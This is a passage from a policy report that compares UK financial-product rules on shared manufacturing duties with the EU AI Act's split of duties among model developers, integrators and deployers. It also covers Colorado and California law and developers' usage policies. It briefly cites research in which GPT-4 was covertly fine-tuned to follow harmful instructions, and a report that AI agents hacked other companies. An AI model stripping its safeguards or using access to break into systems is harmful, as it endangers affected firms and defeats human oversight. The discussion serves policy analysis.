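| Makes an investment that another firm puts in its own product, with no arrangement between them and no tailoring | Outside the Duty for that product |
| Supplies a derivative as a hedge on general commercial terms, without tailoring it to the product | Outside the Duty, for certain uses |
| Supplies a derivative on terms the manufacturer requested, with no significant input of its own | Outside the Duty |
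| Develops a custom option for the product | Secondary manufacturer |
| Has substantive control over the product | Principal manufacturer |

The exclusion for general commercial terms covers only derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on another asset. The manufacturer must be using the derivative to hedge its own risk on the product, or to meet investment objectives within a pension scheme or an insurance-based investment, and the supplier must have no larger role in the product. A bank that sells the same standard hedge to 50 firms could use the exclusion, but not if it adapted the hedge to suit one firm's retail product.

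The FCA considers the supplier's connection with retail customers remote enough to justify an exclusion. Without one, the bank might feel obliged to investigate all 50 products, although it had no say in how the firms designed or sold them. The disadvantage is that a fault in a standard component can affect every product that contains it. Other regulatory principles and rules would still apply to the bank, and each manufacturer would remain responsible for the product it built.

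The boundary is less clear for components made to order. In the FCA's structured product example, the supplier creates the option to the manufacturer's specification and counts as a secondary manufacturer. Yet the draft rules exclude a derivative supplied on terms "specifically requested by the manufacturer" if the supplier has no significant input. The two are compatible only if the supplier does significant design work in developing the option.

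Suppliers may have a reason to contribute less to a product's design if contributing more could bring them under the Duty. Suppose a manufacturer asks a bank for an option that would expose customers to sudden losses. The bank may be outside the Duty if it supplies exactly what the manufacturer requested, but it may become a secondary manufacturer if it suggests a safer design and helps to develop it. The FCA could reduce this problem by clarifying that a supplier can warn a manufacturer about a flaw without taking on a manufacturer's duties.

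### When reliance is reasonable

The FCA proposes to turn its guidance that firms need not oversee each other into a rule. It would also add a right of reasonable reliance, allowing a firm to trust another firm's information or actions unless there is reason to doubt them. In return, a firm that shares information would have to take reasonable care that the recipient can rely on it.

In another of the FCA's examples, an investment manager provides a model portfolio to a financial adviser. The adviser relies on the manager for the portfolio's design, risk rating and target market, so it does not have to repeat the manager's risk analysis. The manager relies on the adviser to decide whether the portfolio suits each client, so it does not have to read client files. But if clients consistently find part of a disclosure document too complicated, the adviser should tell the manager so that the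 manager can correct it.

A firm could no longer rely on another once doing so became unreasonable, for example after learning of clear signs that the other firm might be causing harm. The FCA describes how an investment bank might respond to signs that distributors are selling its structured products outside the target market. The bank considers whether customers face a material risk of harm and looks for the cause. If its description of the target market was unclear, the bank considers revising it. If a distributor trained its staff badly, the bank gives feedback and considers changing its own distribution strategy. The bank would generally be expected to end the relationship with a distributor only if other reasonable steps had failed.

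If the evidence shows only a difference of judgement, with no material risk of harm, the bank can continue to rely on the distributor. This is more specific than the 2007 guide. The bank has to respond to a pattern of harm, but does not have to inspect the distributor's compliance systems.

Early warnings are harder to judge. Three complaints about a new product may come from three unlucky customers or be the first signs of widespread mis-selling. The FCA expects firms to investigate trends in complaints and work together to find the cause, but it does not say how many complaints make a trend.

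The FCA might also hear about problems later than it does now. At present, a firm must notify the FCA when it becomes aware that another firm in the chain is not, or may not be, complying with the Duty. Under the proposals, a firm would report only material concerns and could first discuss them with the other firm. This should prevent reports about minor disagreements, but the draft rules set no deadline for the discussion. By contrast, Australian manufacturers must report a significant sale outside the target market within 10 business days.

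### How much information to collect

Firms told the FCA that they were collecting large amounts of data they did not use, often in inconsistent formats and of uneven quality. Under the draft guidance, a firm would not have to request or share more than the recipient reasonably needs to meet its obligations. Manufacturers would generally look for trends across the target market, and could use totals or a representative sample instead of records on individual customers. The FCA encourages firms to use industry templates, but does not want to impose one set of data on every market.

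The amount of information a manager needs would depend on the fund's risk. For a simple fund that tracks a well-known index, the manager might need only clear disclosures and a way to notice problems. For a complex fund that uses leverage, the manager would look for signs that customers had misunderstood the product or suffered harm, asking platforms and advisers for information where appropriate. It might also restrict the fund to advised sales.

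The FCA's example of a short-term loan shows why firms still need to share some data. The lender can see that customers are extending their loans and repeatedly paying late fees, while the broker that introduces them can see that the same people are making several applications within a short period. Either firm might miss how serious the problem is without the other's information, so the FCA expects them to share data and monitor the loan more closely than a safer product.

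When a manufacturer cannot get the information, the draft guidance suggests sending distributors a periodic survey, or asking the next firm in the chain for sales data and the names of other firms involved. If distributors do not reply, the manufacturer should use whatever information it has. If it has none and no way to find any, it may not need to do more. Distributors that fail to share information may be breaking the rules.

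This is realistic about funds sold through platforms, but it could also excuse the lack of effort that the FCA criticised in its 2021 review of asset managers. A manufacturer that collects little data about its customers has little reason to doubt its distributors, and so can more easily justify relying on them. But a short question can reveal a serious problem, as one fund manufacturer in the FCA's July 2026 review found.

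### Why the FCA wants to change the rules

In 2025 the Chancellor, Britain's finance minister, asked the FCA to address concerns about how the Duty applied to wholesale firms. The FCA concluded that some firms were repeating checks that others in the chain were better placed to make, or were spending money to prove that the Duty did not apply to them. It refused to exempt wholesale firms completely, as some in the industry wanted, because it did not want distributors alone to answer for the whole chain. Under a full exemption, an adviser would be responsible for faults it could not correct, since it cannot redesign a structured product or change the price of an option inside it.

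The evidence for the reform comes mainly from firms, trade bodies and the FCA's advisory panels, although the FCA says its own supervisory analysis also supports the reform. Many of these firms would save money if the rules changed. Their complaints may still be right, but the FCA has not measured how much work is duplicated.

The FCA estimates that the whole package of changes, including those unrelated to joint manufacture, would have a one-off cost of about £92 million for roughly 36,000 firms, with a range of £36 million to £106 million. To cover the central figure over ten years, firms would together have to save about £11 million a year, or around £300 each. The FCA considers this likely but does not estimate the total savings.

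The calculation also assumes the changes will cost consumers nothing. If weaker checks caused an extra £11 million of harm a year, firms would have to save about twice as much for the package to break even. The FCA thinks harm beyond tolerable levels is unlikely because the Duty's main protections would remain. It intends to watch complaints and other evidence of customers' outcomes, but does not plan to evaluate these changes separately from its general review of the Duty.

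### Where the customer complains

The Financial Services Consumer Panel (2026), a statutory body that advises the FCA on consumers' interests, supports the division between principal and secondary manufacturers and fully agrees with the proposals on firms' roles and on sharing information. But it objects that the FCA has concentrated on dividing risk between firms and not considered what happens to a customer when something goes wrong. It worries that manufacturers will pass customers back and forth, and wants the FCA to specify where customers should complain.

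Suppose an investor loses £5,000 because of a fault in a structured product. The adviser says the manufacturer designed it badly. The manufacturer blames a custom option made by another firm, and that firm says it followed the manufacturer's instructions. Each firm may have a reasonable argument, but the investor has probably never heard of the firm that made the option and cannot tell who is right.

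The Financial Services Consumer Panel suggests that the principal manufacturer could be liable to the customer first and then recover money from its partners. If the option caused 60% of a £5,000 loss, the principal would pay the investor the full £5,000 and recover £3,000 from the firm that made the option. The investor would not have to wait while the two firms argued about the percentage.

The principal manufacturer would bear the loss if its partner could not pay, and might avoid small suppliers for that reason. But unlike the investor, it can choose its partners and negotiate terms with them. The suggestion would need more detail for products with two principal manufacturers. It also would not settle a dispute over whether the product or the adviser was at fault.

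The FCA's consumer panel raised the question of redress before the consultation began. The FCA replied in the consultation paper that clearer responsibilities should make it easier to see who must deal with any harm. Under the draft rules, however, the written agreement is meant to make each manufacturer's role clear to the firms and the FCA, and firms do not have to show it to customers. An investor could therefore have to approach several firms to find out which is responsible, even if those firms had divided their duties well. Customers can sue over breaches of PROD 3 but not over breaches of the Duty.

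## How AI law divides duties between developers and deployers

The EU's AI Act gives separate duties to the firm that develops a general-purpose model, the firm that builds an application on it and the organisation that uses the application. Model developers' duties have applied since August 2025. Most duties for high-risk applications, such as tools that screen CVs, will start in December 2027. A firm can change roles, for instance by using a system for a new purpose or by retraining a model heavily enough.

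### What each firm must do under the AI Act

The Act distinguishes the provider of a model from the provider of a system (a finished application). The system provider is the firm, normally the integrator, that develops the system and puts it on the market under its own name. The table follows the current text of the Act, which the law firm Osborne Clarke reproduces in its *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

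| Role | Main duties | When they apply |
|---|---|---|
| Developer of a general-purpose model | Document the model for regulators and integrators, have a copyright policy, publish a summary of the training data | Since 2 August 2025 |
| Developer of a model with systemic risk | All of the above, and also evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure | Since 2 August 2025 |
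| Provider of a high-risk system | Manage risks, check data quality, write instructions, design for human oversight, assess compliance | From 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment |
| Deployer of a high-risk system | Follow the instructions, oversee and monitor the system, keep logs, inform the people affected | From 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment |

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the AI Act to postpone the high-risk duties, which were due to apply in August 2026. It entered into force on 27 July. For high-risk systems in regulated products such as medical devices, the duties now apply from 2 August 2028.

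Recruitment shows how the two sets of high-risk duties fit together. The integrator that makes a CV-screening tool must identify the risks of normal use and reasonably foreseeable misuse, and design the tool so that a person can oversee it. It generally checks its own compliance, without an outside assessor. The retailer that uses the tool must follow the integrator's instructions and assign oversight to trained staff with the authority to intervene. It must also make sure any data it controls is relevant to the tool's purpose, keep the logs for at least six months, and tell applicants that it is using the tool.

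A financial distributor has to work out which of its own clients a product suits. Article 26 of the EU AI Act, which sets out the deployer's duties, has no direct equivalent. The closest is the fundamental rights impact assessment in Article 27, in which a deployer describes which groups of people its use of the system is likely to affect and how it might harm them. But this applies only to public bodies, private firms that provide public services, and firms that use AI to judge creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance, so an ordinary retailer that uses AI to screen job applicants does not have to do one.

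Some duties for AI applications are already divided between developers and deployers. Since 2 August 2026, chatbot developers have had to build in a notice that the user is talking to a machine, while deployers have had to disclose certain uses to the public. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) gives the example of a shop that analyses customers' facial expressions to choose which advertisements to show them. The shop has to put up a notice about this because the software's developer is not there to do so.

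### What developers tell regulators and integrators

Under Article 53, a model developer must keep two sets of documentation. The developer gives the fuller set, on request, to national authorities and the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. This set covers how the developer trained and tested the model and the results of its evaluation. Annex XI lists further required details, including the model's architecture, the origin of its data, and the computing power and energy used in training.

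The other set is for integrators. Under Annex XII, it must cover the tasks the model is meant to perform, the kinds of system it can go into, the developer's usage policy, the necessary hardware and software, the format and maximum size of inputs and outputs, and the type and origin of the training data. This information must let integrators understand what the model can and cannot do and meet their own duties under the Act. The developer may protect its trade secrets.

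Annex XII does not expressly require test results. An integrator making a CV-screening tool would want to know whether the model scores the same CV differently when the applicant's name changes. The developer might mention this as a known limitation, but may never have tested for it. British insurance distributors had a similar problem when manufacturers said they had completed a value assessment but did not explain the result.

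Developers can sign the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to help show that they comply. Measure 1.2 of its transparency chapter asks signatories to publish a contact point, give integrators the documentation intended for them, and answer reasonable requests for more, normally within 14 days. Google has set up a contact point (*EU AI Act Model Documentation Point Of Contact*), and OpenAI takes document requests from integrators through a form (*Submit an EU AI Act inquiry*). Neither page shows how useful the answers are.

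An integrator that gets a poor answer can complain to the Commission under Article 89, *Monitoring Actions*. According to the European Commission, it must identify itself and provide enough information to assess the alleged breach. An integrator whose whole product depends on one developer's model may hesitate to complain. Unless the retailer builds the application itself, it has no right to the documentation or to complain under Article 89, and has to rely on the integrator's instructions.

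Some developers of open-weight models do not have to prepare either set of documentation. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) limit this exemption to models without systemic risk that have a free and open-source licence, which may not restrict how people use the model. A developer that forbids dangerous uses in its licence therefore loses the exemption. This gives developers a strange incentive to leave out such safeguards, though some may still prefer to keep them and prepare the documentation.

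The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps a computer performs. Under Article 55, the developer of such a model must assess and reduce its large-scale risks, protect it from theft, and test it, including by trying to make it misbehave. The developer can do most of this without knowing who the deployers are, so these duties are the least like defining a target market of any in the Act.

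### When a firm takes on another firm's role

Under Article 25, *Responsibilities along the AI value chain*, a deployer or other firm becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its own name on one already on the market, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk.

Suppose a retailer buys a general writing assistant and sets it up to rank job applicants. The assistant was not a high-risk system, but ranking applicants is a high-risk use, so the retailer becomes the provider. It now has to manage the system's risks, document the system and assess its compliance, tasks the Act otherwise gives to a software company. It is less clear whether a manager who pastes a few CVs into the assistant has already changed its purpose. The AI Office is preparing guidelines on responsibilities along the value chain and on substantial modification,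 according to the think tank CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026).

The AI Act makes a firm that changes an AI system's purpose responsible for the whole system. EU investment law is more lenient about a similar decision. A bank that sells a product through a channel the manufacturer did not intend remains a distributor, but must analyse and report the decision. The AI Act's rule discourages careless changes, but it can also give the most demanding duties to the firm that knows least about how the system works.

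The original provider therefore has to help. The European Union rewrote Article 25(2) in 2026 to specify that this help includes technical documentation, information about known limitations and ways the system fails, and access for testing. A provider can opt out by clearly ruling out high-risk use.

Article 25(4) also requires the provider of a high-risk system to make a written agreement with the firms that supply its models and other components. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help the provider needs. It resembles the agreements between British firms that make a financial product together. Once the duty applies, breaking it can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for smaller firms.

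Suppliers of free, open-source components are exempt from the agreement, unless the component is a general-purpose model. It is hard to see how the agreement will work for an open-weight model that thousands of firms have downloaded without contacting the developer. The developer could perhaps publish standard terms, but these would do little to help an integrator with an unusual question.

A firm can also become responsible for a model without changing it. If a developer outside the EU clearly excludes the European market but an integrator puts the model in a product it sells there, the Commission treats the integrator as the model's provider, and the integrator would have to document a model it did not train.

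### How much retraining makes a new model?

An integrator often fine-tunes a model, which means training it further on a smaller set of data. The Act does not specify when this makes the integrator the provider of a new model. In its guidelines, the European Commission considers that this happens only if the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk change significantly. Its indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the computing power used to train the original model. The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

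A common rule of thumb for estimating the compute used to train a language model is to multiply the number of parameters by the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training data, and then by six. A model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens would have taken about 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. A third of that is 2.1 × 10²⁴, so an integrator would have to train the model on another five trillion tokens to reach the threshold. If it used 150 billion tokens, or 1% of the original amount, it would remain an integrator.

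If the integrator does not know how much compute was used to train the original model and cannot estimate it, the Commission substitutes a fixed threshold. This is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ FLOP for any other general-purpose model. The Commission generally considers a model that produces text, images or video to be general-purpose if its training used more than 10²³ FLOP.

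| Original model | Training compute | Threshold if known | Threshold if unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| No systemic risk | 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 2.1 × 10²⁴ | 3.3 × 10²² |
| Systemic risk | 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 2 × 10²⁵ | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |

Training the first model on 150 billion more tokens takes about 6.3 × 10²² FLOP. That is well below the threshold that applies if the integrator knows how much compute the original training used, but nearly twice the threshold that applies if it doesn't. The integrator's legal position may therefore depend on whether the developer tells it that figure. Computing power is on the Annex XI list of information for regulators but not on the Annex XII list for integrators, so the developer has no clear duty to disclose it to integrators.

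An integrator that passes the threshold only has to document its modification and the data it used, and have a copyright policy for that data. But if the original model had systemic risk, the integrator, as the new provider, must also notify the Commission and take on all the duties in Article 55. The Commission's reason is that the original developer could not reasonably have foreseen how such a large modification would change the risk.

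When an integrator fine-tunes a model through an API, the integrator chooses the data, but the training takes place on the developer's servers. The Commission decides case by case which of them has modified the model, and considers control of the weights an important factor. A developer that never releases its weights may therefore remain responsible for changes its customers requested.

### Why computing power is a poor measure of risk

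The European Commission calls training compute "an imperfect proxy" for what a model can do, but uses it because firms can estimate it fairly easily. It expected few modifications to pass the compute threshold at first. In its *General FAQ*, the Commission also says that firms that modify a model become providers only in exceptional circumstances.

Cheap modifications can still have large effects. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) cites research by Davidson and colleagues on ways to improve a model after its main training. Most of the methods in that research improved test results more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and many improved them more than a twentyfold increase would have. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% of the original training. If compute was proportional to cost, a modification could greatly improve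 a model while using about a thirtieth of the compute that the Commission's threshold allows.

Some modifications need no training. For example, an integrator can give a model a web browser and software that lets it carry out a series of actions. This may make the model far more useful, and more dangerous, without increasing its training compute.

A model's safeguards are also easy to remove. Williams and colleagues describe one experiment in which researchers covertly fine-tuned GPT-4 through OpenAI's API so that it would act on harmful instructions. In another, fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data accidentally weakened models' safeguards. An integrator could weaken the safeguards in its CV-screening tool the same way without noticing.

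The one-third rule is only an indication, so the Commission could in principle treat a small but dangerous modification as creating a new model. But that would be hard to reconcile with its public assurances, and a firm that had relied on the threshold would have good reason to object. The rule probably works better for deciding who should document new training data than who should be responsible for new dangers.

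### Enforcement so far

The Commission could not enforce the developers' duties in their first year. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information, examine models, order changes and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, as Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) explains. It can also restrict or withdraw a model. However, it still prefers to discuss compliance with developers first, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*.

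On 24 August, the AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information, with additional questions for those whose models have systemic risk (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). More than 30 developers received them (TIC's en la Web, *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act*, 2026). In October, *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) relayed a Euronews report that the AI Office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic because their AI agents had hacked other companies. Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. None of these accounts mentions a fine.

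The AI Office may not have enough people to do much more. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a Pour Demain report that found the office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended having at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

Dividing duties between firms has also divided supervision between authorities. If a model developer makes its own CV-screening tool, the AI Office supervises both the model and the tool. If an independent integrator makes the tool, a national authority supervises the integrator and the AI Office supervises the model's developer. A national authority that cannot get the information it needs about the model can ask the AI Office for help. But 高 reports that as of March 2026, only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission which authority would be their point of contact, though the deadline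 was August 2025.

### Colorado and California

Colorado passed a law in 2024 that required developers and deployers of high-risk AI systems to take reasonable care, and required deployers to assess the systems' impact every year. The law never took effect. On 14 May 2026 the governor signed a replacement, which is due to take effect on 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by the AI company x.AI delays it, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

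Colorado's new law covers automated tools that "materially influence" important decisions about people. It drops the earlier act's duty of care and annual assessments but keeps disclosure and record-keeping duties for both developers and deployers, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. Only the state attorney general can enforce it, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation.

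The deployer provides most of what the affected person receives. A lender that uses such a tool to decide on a loan must tell the applicant beforehand. If it refuses the loan, it must explain the decision and how to find out more about the tool and the data behind it. The applicant can also ask for a person to reconsider the refusal, according to Mondaq's *What to Know About Colorado's Repeal and Replacement*.

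These duties suit the lender, which has the application and can change the decision. But Colorado no longer requires much of the work that might have prevented a bad decision, and now relies more on disclosure, which British and Australian financial regulators had found insufficient on its own. The right to a human review makes Colorado's notices more useful than an ordinary product leaflet, as long as people who are refused have the time and confidence to ask for one.

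Colorado's AI law limits a developer's liability to uses the developer intended, marketed or agreed to by contract, according to Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation*. The developer of a general-purpose model might therefore reduce its liability by describing its intended uses narrowly. However, developers and deployers cannot shift responsibility for discrimination claims by contract, according to Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026).

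California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The largest developers must publish how they manage catastrophic risks, and all covered developers must publish a new model's intended uses and any general restrictions on its use. New York passed a similar law, the RAISE Act. Both laws mainly concern dangers such as a model that helps someone make a biological weapon, and they place no comparable duties on deployers such as lenders or retailers.

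### Other ways to divide the work

Lawmakers could assign a duty to the firm that controls the system, the firm that could foresee the harm, the firm that benefits, or the firm best able to do the work. These are often different firms. For example, an integrator might build a CV-screening tool by fine-tuning an open-weight model and accidentally make it less fair to older applicants.

Control is a reason to hold the integrator responsible, because it chose the training data and holds the modified weights. The developer could have foreseen that people would fine-tune its model, but probably not this particular fault. An integrator making a recruitment tool, however, should expect a risk of age discrimination. The developer may well have the most skilled testers. The retailer saves its recruiters' time, the integrator earns fees, and the developer may earn nothing directly from a model it gave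 away.

Control and foreseeability are the better guides to who should prevent the harm, because a firm can only prevent it if it can find and correct the fault. Capability is a good reason to make the developer help, for instance by supplying tests that a small integrator could run. Benefit is a weaker reason to give a firm a particular task, since a firm can make money from a system without understanding it. It matters more in deciding who should pay for harm. Maria Basso of the World Economic Forum argues more broadly in 高's article that the companies behind the underlying technology share responsibility because they have a direct interest in it.

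*Effective Accountability Along the AI Value Chain*, a proposal from the software industry trade association BSA, would divide duties among developers, integrators and deployers according to what each knows and can do. The developer would describe how it designed and trained the model. The integrator would be responsible for the changes it makes, and the deployer would oversee the system, review its output and receive complaints.

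This is a sensible starting point and close to how the AI Act works, but the information a firm has depends partly on what it chooses to collect. BSA writes that developers generally lack information about how other companies use their tools. A developer that offers its model through an API could learn more by examining requests or asking its customers, much as fund managers could have pressed platforms harder for data about investors. If its duties extend only to what it already knows, it has a reason to avoid learning more. BSA also counts a firm that fine-tunes a model as an integrator, but doesn't propose how much the firm must change the model before it should have a developer's duties.

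Williams and colleagues focus on that problem. They compare regulating the firms that modify models with requiring the original developers to control the risks of modification. A third option is to add no regulation and rely on voluntary guidance and existing liability law.

Regulating those who modify models would let an authority act directly against a firm that had removed a model's safeguards. But a great many people and firms modify models. Hugging Face, an online library, reportedly held more than 900,000 models by early 2025, many of them apparently modified versions of others. Small firms might struggle with the cost of complying, and some would not know enough about the original model to test it properly.

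Original developers are fewer and have more resources than those who modify their models. They could check who their customers are, watch for dangerous fine-tuning and cut off access when they find it, or leave a margin of safety for later changes when they test their models. Much of this is impractical once the weights are public. These measures could also lead developers to forbid harmless modifications, or to store and search large amounts of their customers' data.

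Williams and colleagues recommend starting with voluntary guidance for both original developers and the firms that modify their models, and including the risks of modification in any rules for original developers. Regulators should then watch for harm and, if these measures are inadequate, regulate some modifiers directly. The suggested test would cover a firm only if the original model is already regulated and the firm has either knowingly weakened the safeguards significantly or has another reason to believe that its changes could create an unacceptable risk. The firm would register with the authority and show either that its changes had not created an unacceptable risk or that it had dealt with the risk.

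Unlike the Commission's one-third rule, this test would cover a firm that deliberately removed a model's safeguards using little compute. It would be harder to apply to the integrator that weakened them by accident, because that firm might have no reason to suspect it had done so. Williams and colleagues also found surprisingly few verifiable cases of harm from modified models, perhaps because it is hard to prove that the modification caused the harm. This finding supports their preference for gathering evidence before regulating thousands of small firms, although regulators would first need a way to find out whether a model that caused harm had been modified.

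## Defining permitted uses for a general-purpose model

A developer cannot list every use of a general-purpose model, but it can prohibit some kinds of use and allow others only with safeguards, as the largest developers do in their usage policies. Some of these policies became more precise in 2026, though it is still hard to tell how often integrators follow them. In the EU, a developer that clearly rules out high-risk use of its system can avoid having to help a firm that uses it that way anyway.

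### Describing uses instead of customers

A fund manager defining a target market describes what investors understand, what they can afford to lose and what they want from the investment. This works because the buyer is also the person who may lose money. A model developer's customer is usually another company, and the person at risk may be a job applicant who has no contract with either company. Even a bank with expert staff, which might look like an ideal customer, could use a model to refuse loans unfairly.

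A developer therefore has to describe uses. The nearest concept in the AI Act is a system's "intended purpose". The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) define this as the use the provider intends, including its specific context and conditions, as described in the provider's instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. Küspert and colleagues point out that EU product law assumes every product has such a purpose. The maker of a CV-screening tool can state one in a sentence, but if the developer of a general assistant writes that it helps with writing, analysis and coding, the description is true but excludes almost nothing. British motor insurers had the same problem when they aimed their policies at anyone who owned a car.

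### What can a developer foresee?

No developer knows everything people will do with its model. How far this excuses the developer depends on whether it failed to foresee a particular deployment, a whole class of use or a hazardous capability.

The particular deployment is the hardest to foresee. A developer could not know that one retailer wants to screen applicants for warehouse jobs, or that almost everyone the retailer hired in the past was under 40. Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2026) requires customers to acknowledge that Google has not tested its robotics models with every make of robot. A fund manager knows just as little about individual savers, and EU rules let it rely on general knowledge of the product. The developer has an equally good reason not to assess each deployment, but it should still tell integrators what to check, because they may not know how such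 models fail.

That excuse does not work for recruitment in general. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, lists "screening, ranking, advancing, or rejecting candidates" among the high-risk uses in its *Usage Policy*. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) and Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) also name employment. A company that writes recruitment into its contracts has foreseen that use and can test the model on typical examples, such as pairs of CVs that differ only in the applicant's name.

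A developer can fairly plead ignorance of a new class of use until it learns of the use or the use becomes common. Software agents, which carry out a series of actions for a user, complicate this. Someone might ask an AI office assistant with access to email and files to draft a memo, and then to sort 50 job applications. Neither the developer nor the integrator set out to make a recruitment tool, but both could have guessed that office workers would sometimes use the assistant for personnel matters.

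Not knowing about a hazardous capability is usually a developer's weakest excuse, because the developer has the model before anyone else and can test it without knowing who the customers will be. Anthropic's *Voluntary commitments* describes thresholds for dangers such as chemical and biological weapons production and automated AI research, and links these thresholds to extra security and safeguards.

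Testing has limits, however. Küspert and colleagues note that general-purpose models can develop capabilities their makers did not intend, and Williams and colleagues think original developers probably cannot predict the risks of every later modification. It seems fair to excuse a developer for a capability that competent testing would have missed, or that an integrator created by retraining the model, but it is not fair to excuse a developer that never tested for such capabilities, or that learned of one later and did nothing.

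Teichmann (2026), in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, proposes a similar division. Model developers would assess broad hazards such as disinformation and malware, and deployers would assess the risks of their own setting. Teichmann argues that this stops every firm in the chain from claiming that the harm was not its responsibility. Some uses, however, fall between the two. Teichmann expects an employer to check its recruitment system for bias, but a retailer that hires 40 people a year makes too few decisions to detect anything but a very large bias. The developer could run the same test on 100,000 CVs. The retailer would still need to check its own results, since its jobs and applicants may differ from those in the developer's test.

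### Four ways to limit use

Developers can list the uses they intend, prohibit others, allow some only with safeguards, or build limits into the model and the terms of access. Each approach has a rough counterpart in finance, though no financial rule applies to these policies.

A list of intended uses is the closest equivalent of a positive target market, but it plays a small part in current policies. Google offers the Gemini API for professional and business purposes and not for consumer use, a category that still covers most of the economy. OpenAI once went much further. Its policy changelog mentions "almost always approved uses" and case-by-case requirements in 2021, and a formal review of applications in 2022. In October 2022 OpenAI stopped making developers wait for approval, and in November it stopped requiring them to register their applications. It said it would use automated and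 manual monitoring instead.

OpenAI's old review resembled the way a careful manufacturer vets its distributors. Today the main developers mostly allow any use they have not restricted. In European finance, by contrast, an adviser needs a reason to sell outside the positive target market.

Prohibited uses resemble a negative target market. All three developers ban malware and child sexual abuse material, for instance, and OpenAI also bans real-money gambling. But a negative target market identifies customers whom the product would harm, and an honest distributor wants to keep them away from it, whereas many prohibited uses of AI involve people who intend to harm someone else. A written ban will not deter many of these people, though it gives the developer grounds to close their accounts.

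Developers also disagree about what to prohibit. The table compares their rules for three uses.

| Use | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google (Gemini API) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | A qualified person must review it, and the patient must know that AI helped to produce it | Tools that give others tailored advice need appropriate involvement by a licensed professional | Banned |
| Screening job applicants | A qualified person must review recommendations, and applicants must know about the AI | No automated high-stakes decisions without human review | No automated decisions that materially harm people's rights without human supervision |
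| Products for under-18s | Allowed under additional guidelines | Allowed, with bans on harmful content | Banned, even if minors are only likely to have access |

Anthropic has the most detailed rules of the three for uses allowed only with safeguards. They cover 11 areas, including law, medicine, credit, insurance, housing and employment. Before anyone acts on a recommendation about a person or passes it on as advice, someone with suitable training or experience and the authority to change it must "meaningfully review" it. The affected person must also be told clearly that AI was involved. If the model controls dangerous equipment, a qualified person must be able to stop it at any time, and something other than the model must enforce limits on speed, force or dose.

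A firm can use the model without human review to explain what a law means in general, to pay an insurance claim in full, or to write internal summaries that are not the final recommendation. The last exception is sensible for most office work but risky in recruitment. If the model leaves an applicant's best qualification out of a summary, the recruiter may reject the applicant without knowing that the model in effect made the decision.

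The closest financial counterpart is a restriction on the sales channel, such as ESMA's view that the six-year note should reach retail clients only through an adviser. In both cases, a qualified person stands between the product and the person it could harm. But investment advisers work for authorised firms, and supervisors can inspect their records. An AI deployer chooses its own reviewer, who needs a licence only if the law already requires one for that work.

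Human review can also miss the people most at risk. Suppose a tool ranks 1,000 applicants and a recruiter reads only the top 100 CVs. The recruiter has reviewed the model's favourable recommendations, but no one has checked the other 900 rejections. Anthropic lists rejecting candidates as a high-risk use in its own right, so this probably breaks its rules, but a busy recruiter might still believe that a human review had taken place.

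Access tiers resemble the trading platform in ESMA's example, where customers had to pass a test before they could trade options. Anthropic blocks some outputs automatically and lets security and life science researchers apply for adjusted safeguards through verification programmes. OpenAI approves exceptions only for a specific partner, use and set of conditions. It also requires platforms to get approval before giving other people direct access to its models. Google may review applications that use less restrictive safety settings.

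These limits are in one way stronger than any a fund manager has, because the developer can refuse an individual request as the user makes it. They suit hazardous capabilities, such as finding ways to break into software. They are much less useful for recruitment, because the model receives the same request whether or not a recruiter later reads the answer. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can no longer control who has access or stop people from removing the safeguards.

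### The opt-out in Article 25(2)

A retailer that sets up a general writing assistant to rank job applicants becomes the provider of a high-risk system. The assistant's original provider normally has to help the retailer, for instance by explaining the assistant's known faults. The current text, in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, exempts the original provider from this duty if it has made clear that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one.

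The exception makes sense because, without it, a retailer could break its contract and then demand help with the forbidden use. A small company with a harmless writing tool would have to be ready to support recruiters, lenders and hospitals. But the exception can also leave the retailer legally responsible for a system even though nobody has to tell it about the system's known faults.

The opt-out covers systems, not models. If an integrator builds a CV-screening tool on a model, the developer still has to document the model for integrators. Article 25(4) separately requires a written agreement, with no matching opt-out. A developer that doesn't want its model in recruitment tools could still refuse to sign the agreement, and the integrator would have to find another model.

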